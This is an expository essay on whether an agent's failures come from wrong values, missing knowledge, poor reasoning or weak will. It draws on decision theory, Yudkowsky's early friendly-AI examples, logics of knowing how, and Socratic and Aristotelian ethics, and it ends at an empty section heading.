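# Wanting a Goal and Knowing How to Reach It: Where an Agent's Failure Occurs

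## What is the difference between wanting an outcome and knowing how to bring it about?

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People are the standard case, but the word also covers firms, animals and some computer programs. We usually explain an agent's actions by what it wants and what it believes about the world. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes the café is on the other side. She would not cross if she lacked either the desire or the belief.

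A bad action can result from a bad goal or from a mistake about how to achieve a good one. A nurse who gives a patient a fatal drug may have wanted to kill the patient, or may have wanted to help and misread the label. The patient dies in both cases, but a clearer label would have prevented only the second death. Locating the fault matters largely because the two faults need different remedies.

An agent's *values* here are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than only as steps towards something else. The *means* to an outcome are the actions that would bring it about.

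### The expected utility rule

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, gives values and beliefs separate symbols. On the standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses, although some philosophers dispute this. The orthodox rule for combining the two is to maximise expected utility. Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o, a number for how much the agent values it, and P<sub>A</sub>(o) for the probability of that outcome given that the agent takes action A. Then

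$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

and the agent should take the action with the largest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The choice changes because the spacing is different: carrying the umbrella is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway.

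With the table's original utilities, the walker would also leave the umbrella if they wrongly believed that the chance of rain was 0.4. Leaving it would then seem worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than the 5 for taking it.

The wrong probability is clearly an error, but the second set of utilities may not be. It may describe a walker who minds rain less, and decision theory in this minimal form doesn't address which desires are appropriate. Utilities can be mistaken when they are supposed to match someone else's values. Suppose the walker, whose own utilities are 10, 5 and 0, asks an assistant to pack the bag. An assistant who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 leaves the umbrella out, and so does one who has the chance right but uses utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Seeing the forecast would lead the first assistant to pack the umbrella, but it wouldn't change the second's decision, because the second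 already had the chance of rain right.

Information can still change what the second assistant does. With those utilities, taking the umbrella becomes the better choice once the chance of rain passes two thirds, so the assistant would pack it if the forecast were 90 per cent. The second assistant and the walker disagree only when the chance of rain is between one half and two thirds. Wrong values can therefore produce the right act for most forecasts, which is one reason to doubt that an observer could always infer the P and the U behind an agent's choices.

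### Dexters and Sinisters

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length proposal for designing AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a planet where the side of the road to drive on is a violently political issue. Dexters want everyone on the right and Sinisters want everyone on the left. Both parties want to minimise traffic accidents because they value human life. They disagree about which side is safer, which can be tested. A traffic controller with the same goal would not need to be told which side to use, and would send cars to whichever side produced fewer accidents.

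Yudkowsky calls a goal with value of its own a *supergoal*, and a step towards it a *subgoal*. A subgoal is desirable because it is predicted to lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's arithmetic, an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to a state worth 14.81 is itself worth 12.29, and it loses that value if the prediction is abandoned. Driving on the left is a subgoal for the Sinisters, so if they accepted a sound crash study in favour of the right, they would have no reason to want to drive on the left.

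A manufacturer might instead vote with the Sinisters because he owns the factory that builds cars for left-hand roads and does not care how many people crash. Facts about road safety would not change his vote, and he may have known the crash study's figures for years. Compensation for refitting the factory might change it, but only by making the safer side profitable for him, which would leave his values as they are. Otherwise, the other voters could outvote him, or he could somehow come to care about the dead.

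Yudkowsky concedes that real inhabitants of such a planet would call the issue a moral question and choose sides partly from loyalty to their faction. A Sinister with thirty years in the movement may by now want the left for its own sake, and no longer because of a belief that the study could correct. The philosopher Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that someone who does one thing in order that another should happen cannot accept the reply "but it won't happen" and still be acting with that intention. By this condition, a Sinister who concedes the whole of the crash study and still votes left is no longer doing so to prevent accidents.

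A fault in what an agent wants and a fault in what it believes can also cancel each other out. Yudkowsky describes a mind that wants a wet sponge, believes that fire makes sponges wet, and sets the sponge on fire. Another mind wants a burnt sponge, believes that water burns sponges, and puts the sponge in water. The table lists these two minds alongside the two whose beliefs are correct.

| What the mind wants | What it believes | What it uses | What it uses after learning the facts |
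|---|---|---|---|
| A wet sponge | Water wets sponges | Water | Water |
| A wet sponge | Fire wets sponges | Fire | Water |
| A burnt sponge | Water burns sponges | Water | Fire |
| A burnt sponge | Fire burns sponges | Fire | Fire |

An onlooker who hoped for a wet sponge would be pleased with the mind in the third row and alarmed by the one in the second. If both minds learned what fire and water do, the second would start acting as the onlooker hoped and the third would stop. Whether more knowledge improves an agent's behaviour, in the onlooker's view, therefore depends on what the agent wanted to begin with.

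### Direction of fit

Philosophers of mind usually explain why evidence should correct a belief but not a want by saying that the two have different *directions of fit*. The idea goes back to an example of Anscombe's, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

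A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* says that a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the agent wants it. A desire for peace is therefore unsatisfied during a war, but not false.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, oppose using the metaphor of direction of fit to explain what beliefs and desires are. They trace its modern versions to Hume's remark that a desire has no "representative quality". The metaphor fails as a description of how people always behave, since people cling to beliefs against the evidence and give up desires they repeatedly fail to satisfy. It is more plausible as a claim about what counts as a fault. A belief that persists against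 good evidence is defective as a belief, but a desire can persist without defect in a world that does not match it. The case of the Dexters and Sinisters needs only this weaker claim.

The shopping list also illustrates a kind of failure that the formula for expected utility leaves out. Suppose the list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine. He may have mistaken the margarine for butter, which is a false belief, or he may have known which tub was which and reached for the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses Anscombe's remark about failures of the second kind, where the agent does not act as he intends and no false belief about the means is to blame: "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". Two terms distinguish these cases. An agent's *epistemic capacity* is its ability to learn the relevant facts and work out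 from them which actions are the means to its goal. Its *competence* is that capacity together with the ability to carry out the action it has chosen.

### Desire and intention

"Wanting" in ordinary speech covers both desire and intention, which work differently. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, considers someone who would like to play basketball and finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. It is rational for this person to desire both but irrational to *intend* both. Bratman argues that people form intentions ahead of time to coordinate their later actions with one another and with other people's, and that a plan can serve this purpose only if the person could carry out all of it given what they believe about the world.

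An intention is an agent's commitment to bring about a particular outcome, and it has to be consistent with the agent's beliefs in a way that a desire does not. Even a strong desire can fall short of an intention. A person can badly want to be in Paris on Friday without planning the trip, but intending to be there requires arranging a way to get there. Intention connects values with knowledge of means, because a person who intends an end and believes that some step is necessary for it is under rational pressure to intend that step or give up the end.

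Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a separate ingredient of the mind. Donald Davidson at first explained acting with an intention as acting from a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He later saw that this account did not easily cover a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Bratman takes intentions to be distinctive states, while *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the view that they are pairs of desires and beliefs. This disagreement matters less for locating a failure than one might expect, because on either view a bad intention can come from bad values or from false beliefs. The honest Sinister and the manufacturer, for example, both intend to keep traffic on the left, but a different fault leads each of them to that intention.

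A person with an innocent intention can also have terrible values. In a variant of another of Anscombe's examples, a man pumping water into the cistern of a house realises that the water is poisoned. He carries on, saying that he doesn't care about that and is only doing his job. He intends to fill the cistern, and would be just as content if nobody drank from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he did not intend their deaths. In terms of the expected utility rule, he assigns the deaths the correct high probability, but his utility function gives them no weight. An assurance that an agent does not intend any harm is therefore weaker than it sounds.

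### Newell's principle of rationality

The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the same picture into artificial intelligence in 1981 with a rule for predicting what an agent will do, which he called the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The principle connects goals to actions through knowledge, without specifying a mechanism or defining a *best* action. It can also be used to diagnose failures. If an agent passes over an action that would have reached a goal, either it did not know that the action would do so or it did not have the goal. This puzzle arises in one of Newell's everyday examples, when someone asks why a person who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 has written 5.

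Newell did not think the principle could predict everything, and he illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess's lover must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other hides the princess's rival, who will marry him if he opens it. The princess knows which door is which, and she knows he will follow her signal. She wants him to live, but she does not want him to marry her rival. No further fact about the doors would settle which one she chooses. The expected utility rule would need a number for how much she values each outcome, which is more detail about what she wants. The principle also does not allow for someone who wants something, knows how to get it and does not act, a possibility philosophers have argued about since antiquity.

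Some engineers have built this division into their programs. *Planning Agents* describes "BDI architectures", which give an artificial agent separate beliefs, desires and intentions, and identifies PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky presented in 1987, as the first to be implemented. Because these programs store beliefs and goals separately, a programmer can check one store for false beliefs and the other for wrong goals.

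### Two kinds of guarantee

Where the fault lies also determines which promises about an agent it breaks. A *guarantee about intention* is an assurance that the agent will keep trying to act well, and a *guarantee about outcome* is an assurance that its actions will turn out well. Yudkowsky's thermostat switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, but in a bad enough heatwave the room may pass 75 with the air conditioning running. The maker has then kept any promise that the device would keep steering towards 73, but broken any promise that the room would be at 73. False beliefs also break the guarantee about outcome. The honest Sinister never stops trying to save lives, but sends cars down the more dangerous side. Wrong values break the guarantee about intention, though the outcome may still be good by luck, as long as the mind that wants a burnt sponge believes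 that water burns. Anyone who guarantees intention therefore has to vouch for the agent's values and for those values not changing. Anyone who guarantees the outcome also has to vouch for the agent's beliefs and execution, or else for some safeguard outside the agent that catches its mistakes.

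## What must an agent know in order to do what it intends?

Suppose a safe has a three-digit combination and locks for good after ten wrong attempts. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and an agent with no clue to the right one can do no better than try ten different ones, which gives it a 1 per cent chance of opening the safe. Wanting the contents more would not improve that chance, because every set of ten combinations has the same expected utility, and caring a thousand times as much about opening the safe would raise them all equally.

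The agent knows that some combination will open the safe, but there is no combination that it knows will open it. Write K for "the agent knows that" and ∃a for "there is an action a such that". Then

$$K\,\exists a\,(a\text{ opens the safe})\ \text{ is true, but }\ \exists a\,K\,(a\text{ opens the safe})\ \text{ is false.}$$

Logicians usually take an agent to know something if it holds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Here there are 1,000 such situations, one for each combination. In each, some number opens the safe, but no single number opens it in all of them. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) uses the philosophers' labels for this contrast, *de dicto* for knowledge of the form K∃ and *de re* for knowledge of the form ∃K. Anyone who has the *de re* kind also has the *de dicto* kind, but not the other way round.

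A clue helps by reducing the number of possible situations. An agent that learned the last digit would have 100 combinations left and a 10 per cent chance of opening the safe. If it learned the last two digits, it would have ten left and would be certain to open the safe, even though it still would not know the combination.

### Knowing which action to take

Most planning programs of the early 1980s relied on the assumption that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform an action that would achieve it. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Moore (1985) used the example of a safe to show what is wrong with this assumption. Anyone with working fingers can physically dial the right number, so the assumption implies that they can open any safe, even without knowing the combination.

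Moore's diagnosis was that the agent also has to know what action to take. "Dial the combination" and "dial 417" may describe the same action, but an agent can follow only the second description, in the way that a computer follows a program. Everyday commands raise the same difficulty. A robot whose owner tells it to move "my favorite block" back to where it was needs to know which block that is and where it used to be. In the simplest case, an agent A can achieve a result P by performing an action ACT if

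$$\exists x\,K_A\big(x=\text{ACT}\ \wedge\ P\text{ would result from } A\text{'s doing ACT}\big)$$

Here the quantifier stands outside the K, as it does in *de re* knowledge.

Requiring an agent to know every step in advance would be too strict for longer plans, because agents often learn what to do later by doing something now. Moore therefore requires only that the agent know its first step and know that it will know what to do at each later one. Someone who has a safe's combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. If that person guesses instead, they have failed to plan, since they could have read the combination.

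To learn a fact from a test, an agent must know more than the result it observes. In Moore's example, an agent dips litmus paper into a solution to find out whether the solution is acid. The agent has to see the paper's colour, know that the test took place, and know how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who walks in later and sees red paper on the table, without knowing about the test, learns nothing about the solution.

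Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, observed that an agent must know a procedure for an act and be able to identify the particular things it applies to. A locksmith may know that a certain kind of safe dial turns left, right and left again, but can't open a given safe without knowing its combination. Someone who knows only the combination can't open it either.

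### Strategies an agent can follow

The same problem arose in logics that computer scientists use to reason about what agents in games and computer systems can achieve. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who does not know it. In one early logic that combined knowledge with strategy, a strategy was any rule assigning an action to each state of the world. One such rule is to type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. This rule always works, so in that logic the robber can open the safe, and even knows that he can. But he can't follow the rule, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is.

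The usual fix is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. This isn't quite enough. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087, regardless of anything" is a uniform strategy that would work, and the robber knows that some such strategy would work, but not which one. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, therefore suggested requiring the agent to know which strategy wins. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones below it. The table applies them to the safe with 1,000 combinations.

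| What the agent has | Example |
|---|---|
| A uniform strategy that it knows will work | The owner has told the agent that the combination is 417 |
| Knowledge that some uniform strategy will work | The owner has set a combination but not revealed it |
| A uniform strategy that will work, without knowing that there is one | The same, except that the agent wrongly suspects the lock is broken |
| A possible way of behaving that would work, but no uniform strategy | The owner has yet to choose the combination, and will not reveal it |

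An agent can move up this table without learning anything useful. The robber has no uniform strategy for opening the safe until the banker sets the code. The robber then has one and knows that he does, but he is no more likely to open the safe than before. The availability of a winning strategy is therefore weak evidence that an agent knew how to win.

### Wang's definition of knowing how

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, puts the order of the quantifiers into a single operator. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to bring about φ, given ψ. Wang evaluates it on a map of states joined by arrows, where each arrow has an action as its label and the map as a whole represents what the agent knows about its own abilities. A plan σ is a finite sequence of actions. It is *strongly executable* at a state if the agent will always be able to perform the next action in it, however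 the earlier ones turn out. Then Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if

$$\exists\sigma\ \forall s\,\Big[\,s\models\psi\ \Rightarrow\ \sigma\text{ is strongly executable at }s\ \text{ and }\ \forall t\,\big(s\xrightarrow{\ \sigma\ }t\ \Rightarrow\ t\models\varphi\big)\Big]$$

where s ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in state s, and the arrow means that carrying out σ from s can lead to t. In other words, one and the same plan has to reach φ from every state where ψ holds, whatever the outcome of each action.

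For the safe, let ψ be "the safe is locked and all ten attempts remain" and φ be "the safe is open". There are 1,000 states where ψ holds. Only the first ten attempts in any plan can make a difference, so every plan leaves the safe locked from at least 990 of these states, and Kh(ψ, φ) is false. If we add to ψ that the combination is 417, only one state remains, "dial 417" works from it, and the formula becomes true. The agent has 1,000 pieces of conditional know-how like this one, but it can't use any of them because it doesn't know the combination. Wang's doctor has the same problem, with two treatments for one symptom and no way to tell which cause is present. The doctor could cure the patient if told the cause, but the wrong treatment may be fatal.

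An agent doesn't need to know which case it is in if one plan works in every case. If the safe never locked the agent out, the agent could dial all 1,000 combinations in order, and would know how to open it without knowing the combination. However, strong executability requires that the agent be able to keep dialling after the safe has opened. *Achieving while maintaining* (2016) suggests that this requirement may be too strong. For example, a driver who plans to turn the key up to three times knows how to start an old car, even if the engine catches on the first turn.

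Wang's plans are also fixed in advance, so they cannot include reading a note and dialling the number on it. Fervari and colleagues use branching strategies instead. In their example, a doctor wants to relieve the pain of a patient who may have an allergy. Pills will work if there is no allergy, but may do nothing if there is one. Surgery is certain to work if there is an allergy, but is not an option otherwise. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the pain even before seeing the result, because "test, then choose" succeeds either way. Without the test, the doctor knows only that some cure exists. Whether an agent knows how to reach its goal therefore depends on whether it can get the missing fact before it has to commit itself.

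### Conclusions the agent has not reached

An agent can also fail when it has every fact it needs. Suppose the owner says that the combination is the last three digits of 7<sup>2026</sup>, and the agent has five minutes. It knows how to multiply, but working through the powers one by one takes 2,025 multiplications. A better mathematician would notice that the last three digits repeat every twenty powers. So 7<sup>2026</sup> ends in the same three digits as 7<sup>6</sup>, which is 117,649, and the combination is 649.

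An extra day would solve the slow agent's problem, so the agent isn't simply missing a fact, even though telling it "649" would also work. Extra time wouldn't help an agent that had never heard about the power of 7.

Standard logics of knowledge cannot represent this difference because they include the principle that an agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. It follows that agents know all the consequences of what they know, which *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017) calls unrealistic and a defect. Moore accepted the principle as a deliberate simplification, comparing it to the "frictionless case" in physics. But an observer who assumes perfect reasoning will tend to mistake slow thinking for bad values. On that assumption, the slow agent already knows that dialling 649 will open the safe. If it then fails to dial 649, an observer applying Newell's principle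 of rationality would conclude that it did not want the safe open.

Wang points out a related oddity in his own logic, where an agent counts as knowing how whenever its abilities include a good plan, even if it would never find that plan. Other models allow for weaker reasoners. Konolige, whose work Moore's report summarises, modelled an agent as a set of beliefs and a deduction process that may derive only some of their consequences. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000), whether an agent knows how to execute a plan depends on what it knows and what inferences it can perform. The example is a plan to look through a window, pick a door and end up at the treasure. A very smart agent can look ahead and work out from what it saw which door to pick, but the same view would not help an agent that could not make that inference.

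Missing facts also make the computation harder, since the agent must find one course of action that works in all the situations it can't tell apart. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that when agents have perfect information, checking what they can bring about takes time proportional to the size of the model. When agents have imperfect information and need uniform strategies, checking is at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The person diagnosing a failure also faces a hard computation. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) shows that even deciding whether a list of claims in Wang's logic could all be true together is among the hardest problems in NP.

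### Knowing when to check

Yudkowsky describes another way a well-meaning agent can do harm. An AI that regards injury to people as bad is about to drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window. To avoid hurting someone, it needs to know that heavy objects fall and can injure the people they hit. It also needs enough computing power and intelligence to predict what this drop will do, and it must realise that dropping a refrigerator calls for more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. If it gives the refrigerator no more thought than it would the bottle, it may miss the most obvious consequences, however much it knows about gravity and however friendly it is.

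An agent cannot decide which acts to check by first working out the consequences of all of them, because that is the work it is trying to limit. Yudkowsky suggests that people get around this by noticing features of the act itself. For example, they can tell that dropping a refrigerator might do irreversible damage before they check whether anyone is on the pavement. He proposes that an AI could use rules of thumb that take little computation while inventing a plan, then check the finished plan for disasters. He concedes that a late check only partly makes up for ignoring a danger earlier. The check can stop a bad plan without supplying the safer one that the agent never thought of.

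Checks that respond to the size of an act can miss harm that comes in small pieces. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that damages its whole memory through a million little decisions, none large enough to attract attention. He called this problem autonomic blindness. He expected designers to solve it before any AI could hurt a person, but thought it imprudent to design an AI on that assumption.

Because thinking takes time, skipping a check is sometimes the right decision. Suppose looking at the pavement uses up time worth 1 unit of utility and would prevent a loss of 10,000 if someone is there. Looking is worthwhile if the chance of a passer-by is above 1 in 10,000. An agent that puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 will not look, and if the street is in fact busy and someone is hurt, its mistake about the street led to the injury. An agent that gave little weight to the injury would not look either,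 but its ignorance would come from not caring.

### Where knowledge ends and execution begins

An agent that knows the combination is 417 may still turn the dial one notch too far. It could have named the right number a moment earlier, so more information or more time to think would not have prevented the mistake, though a larger dial might have.

Circumstances can also stop an agent from using what it knows. Wang's examples are a pianist with a broken arm, who may still know how to play, and a chef without sugar, who still knows how to make a cake. The condition ψ covers the chef's case, because the chef knows how to make a cake *given* the ingredients.

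Slips are a bigger problem for Wang's definition. If an attempt to dial 417 occasionally produces another number, no plan is certain to open the safe, so by this definition the agent does not know how to open it. Wang requires certainty to exclude luck, since someone who bought the winning lottery ticket did not know how to win the lottery. But the requirement also excludes nearly every human skill. Wang leaves probability out as a first step, so an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success counts as not knowing how, just like one with a 1 per cent chance. For locating faults, it seems better to treat "dial 417" as the action and the slip as a failure to perform it.

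Philosophers also disagree about what knowing how is, and this affects which failures count as failures of knowledge. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946 that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that something is the case. Wang notes that the natural alternative is to treat it as a kind of ability. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001, against Ryle, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) sets out their analysis: a person knows how to do something if there is a particular way that the person knows is a way to do it, and the person thinks of that way in a "practical mode of presentation". This is the ∃K form again, with an added condition on how the agent grasps the action.

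Someone who has memorised a swimming manual may still sink on getting into the water. If knowing how is an ability, this person may know every relevant fact and lack only the skill. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the person does not yet grasp those facts in the practical way, so the gap is in their knowledge. The pianist with the broken arm is a harder case for anyone who equates know-how with present ability, because on that view the fracture has destroyed some knowledge. The two views therefore draw the boundary between epistemic capacity and execution in different places. Both capacity and execution belong to competence, though, and neither view gives any reason to doubt that the swimmer wanted to stay afloat.

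## Do people act badly from ignorance or from lack of will?

Socrates held that nobody does wrong willingly, a view philosophers call *Socratic intellectualism*. If he was right, people who seem to want the wrong things are acting from ignorance. The manufacturer who votes for the more dangerous side of the road, for example, would want what everyone else wants but would be mistaken about how to get it.

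### The Socratic argument

In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), a young visitor to Athens named Meno suggests that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. When Socrates asks whether anyone desires bad things, Meno says he thinks some people do, either because they mistake them for good things or while knowing that they are bad. Socrates replies that those who are mistaken actually desire good things. He argues that those who know a thing is bad also know that it will harm them and that harm makes people miserable. Since nobody wants to be miserable, nobody wants what they know to be bad. He concludes that everyone desires the good, so one person can be better than another only in the ability to obtain it.

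This argument covers only things that are bad for the person who gets them. The manufacturer profits at other people's expense, and he can know that without wishing misery on himself. To include him, Socrates needs the further claim that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, which Plato has him defend in other dialogues. A few lines later, Socrates casts doubt on defining virtue as ability. He argues that getting gold unjustly is not a virtue and that going without gold can be one. Two people who are equally able to get gold can evidently differ in how they are willing to get it.

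The argument in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation) concerns people who harm themselves. Most people, Socrates tells the teacher Protagoras, think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about. They believe that a man can know he ought to stop drinking and carry on because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates tries to show that this explanation is absurd:

1. People call some pleasures bad only because they lead to disease, poverty or other pains later. They call painful things such as surgery good only because of the benefits that follow. Once they count all the consequences, "good" means pleasant and "bad" means painful.
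2. To say that a man knowingly did something bad because pleasure overcame him is therefore to say that he did it because the good overcame him.
3. That good must have been too small to outweigh the bad, or he would have done nothing wrong. He accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
4. Pleasures and pains seem larger when they are near, as objects do. An "art of measurement" would correct for this and lead people to choose the greater good.
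5. The man who made the bad exchange lacked this art, so being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

Protagoras hesitates over the first step because he thinks it safer to say that some pleasant things are not good. Even if we grant that step, the bad exchange alone does not show that the man acted from ignorance. He may have misjudged the amounts, or he may have known how bad the exchange was and made it anyway. Socrates rules out the second possibility by saying that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks bad instead of the good, but this is close to what he set out to prove.

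The comparison with distance also fits two different drinkers. Suppose an evening's wine brings 10 units of pleasure and the hangover brings 30 units of pain. One man drinks because he expects only 8 units of pain, and he would stop if someone convinced him of the true figure. His friend correctly expects 30 but counts tomorrow's pain at a quarter of tonight's. He therefore counts the hangover as only 7.5, so he drinks too, and no fact about hangovers would stop him. Socrates insists that near and distant pleasures differ only in amount, so he would say that the friend has also measured badly. But that assumes there is a fact about how much weight tomorrow deserves and that the friend has got it wrong, and the friend might reply that he just cares less about tomorrow.

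Socrates also concludes that if bad choices come from ignorance, teaching should cure them. Plato has him tease the public for refusing to pay the sophists, the professional teachers who claimed to provide that cure.

### Aristotle on ends and means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing as given and works backwards from it until he reaches something he can do now. In Book VI, Aristotle says that moral virtue gives a person the right target, and practical wisdom enables him to find the way to hit it.

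Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean skill at achieving any goal, good or bad. A clever bad man can deliberate correctly and achieve his goal, even though it is a great evil. This resembles the later claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. But practical wisdom requires a correct view of ends as well as cleverness, and Aristotle thinks wickedness makes people mistaken about ends. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also agrees with Socrates that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do.

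Aristotle blames people who are ignorant of what they ought to do, but he pardons people who are ignorant of their particular circumstances, such as a man who gives someone a drink to save him and kills him, or one who fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. If a man harms someone unknowingly and is not sorry when he finds out, Aristotle says that he did not act voluntarily, but reserves the word "involuntary" for people who regret what they did. Regret matters because it is evidence of what the man would have done if he had known. A drunk may also not know what he is doing, but Aristotle thinks his actions result from the drink and not from the ignorance.

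Greek philosophers called weakness of will *akrasia*, which translators often render as incontinence. Socrates denied that it exists, and Aristotle objects that this denial conflicts with experience. In Book VII, *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, he contrasts the profligate, who pursues every present pleasure because he thinks he should, with the incontinent man, who pursues it despite thinking he shouldn't.

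Aristotle explains how this can happen by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. A man may know that dry food is good for people but not register that the food in front of him is dry. People who are asleep, mad or drunk still have their knowledge in a sense, but they can't use it, and Aristotle thinks that strong passion puts people in a similar state. Someone in this state may say the right things, just as a drunk can recite the philosopher Empedocles without taking in the meaning. He might have a general rule against tasting sweet things but also think that they are pleasant. When he sees that the food in front of him is sweet, his appetite moves him to take it.

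Aristotle admits that this concedes a good deal to Socrates. At the moment of eating, the man either lacks the relevant knowledge of this particular case or has it only as a drunk has the verses he recites. The explanation works best for people who get carried away, whom Aristotle calls impetuous. He also recognises a second type of incontinence, weakness, in which people deliberate first and then fail to stand by their conclusion. It is harder to believe that these people have lost sight of what they know.

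### Acting against one's own judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. An ice-cream dessert at a college dinner has one slice for each person, and Austin takes two, without losing control or snatching. He observes that people often "succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

Could Austin sincerely have judged, as he took the second slice, that he ought to leave it? The answer depends on how value judgements relate to motivation. According to *motivational internalism*, anyone who judges an act to be best necessarily has some motivation to do it. According to *motivational externalism*, the motivation has to come from something other than the judgement, such as a desire to do what is best.

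R. M. Hare defended an extreme form of internalism in 1952. He argued that the function of a value judgement is to guide conduct, so "I ought to leave it" must settle the question "What shall I do?" On his view, only a command to oneself can settle that question, and anyone who sincerely assents to such a command carries it out if they can. Someone who could have left the slice but took it therefore did not really judge that he ought to leave it. Hare allowed for people who are psychologically unable to resist, such as Medea when she is overcome by emotion, and for people who say "ought" but mean only that others would disapprove. Austin does not seem to belong to either group.

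An extreme externalist would say that judging an act to be best is like judging it to be chic, which affects what people do only if they care about being chic. Hare replied that, on this view, ignoring the best act should seem no odder than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up a different one, but most people do find it odder. If Hare was right, teaching someone to accept that an act is best is enough to make them do it when they can, whereas an externalist thinks they might accept it completely and remain unmoved.

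Davidson tried in 1970 to show that weakness of will is possible under a milder internalism. By his definition, an agent acts incontinently in doing *b* if he does it intentionally, believes he could do *a* instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered. Two plausible principles seem to make such action impossible. The first is that if people want to do *a* more than *b* and think they are free to do either, they will do *a* if they intentionally do one of them. The second is that if people judge *a* better than *b*, they want to do *a* more.

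Davidson responded by distinguishing two judgements. "All things considered, *a* is better" is conditional, because it concerns only how the agent's reasons add up. "*a* is better" is an outright conclusion, and the two principles apply only to outright conclusions. The encyclopedia compares the incontinent agent to Hercule Poirot when he sees that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. The agent has likewise added up his reasons without drawing the outright conclusion. He does not contradict himself, but he is irrational, because he breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is that one should do what one judges best in the light of all the available reasons.

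Bratman offered a case that Davidson's account excludes. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend assumes that Sam must think it best to drink, Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam has concluded outright that abstaining is best, so Davidson would have to say that Sam is misdescribing his own mind. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since think that such cases are real.

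If they are, Sam's failure is neither ignorance nor a straightforward case of wrong values, since he knows what the wine will do and already believes that a clear head matters more. It is also not a slip like dialling the wrong number, because he pours each glass on purpose. The expected utility rule can describe him only by assigning the wine a higher utility, which amounts to Hare's answer that Sam never really thought it best to abstain. The remedy is different too, because Sam needs someone to take the bottle away.

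Externalists find Sam easier to explain. Michael Stocker argued that mood, energy and interest all affect whether people want what they value. Alfred Mele pointed out that a nearby reward can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on it. He keeps Socrates' observation about nearness without attributing a false belief to the person. But externalists have difficulty explaining how Sam differs from someone under a compulsion if his motivation is so far out of line with his judgement.

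Weakness of will can also lead people to do the right thing. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to pursue a PhD in chemistry. She is restless and sad, her talents lie elsewhere, and one day she impulsively quits, against her own judgement. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, because "an agent's best judgment is just another belief" and most of what Emily believes and wants supports leaving. Traditionalists reply that anyone who acts against her own conclusion has reasoned badly, however well it turns out. Both sides can accept that Emily is wrong about what is best and fails to act on that judgement, and that these two faults cancel out, as do those of the mind that wants a burnt sponge and puts it in water.

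### The good will and moral luck

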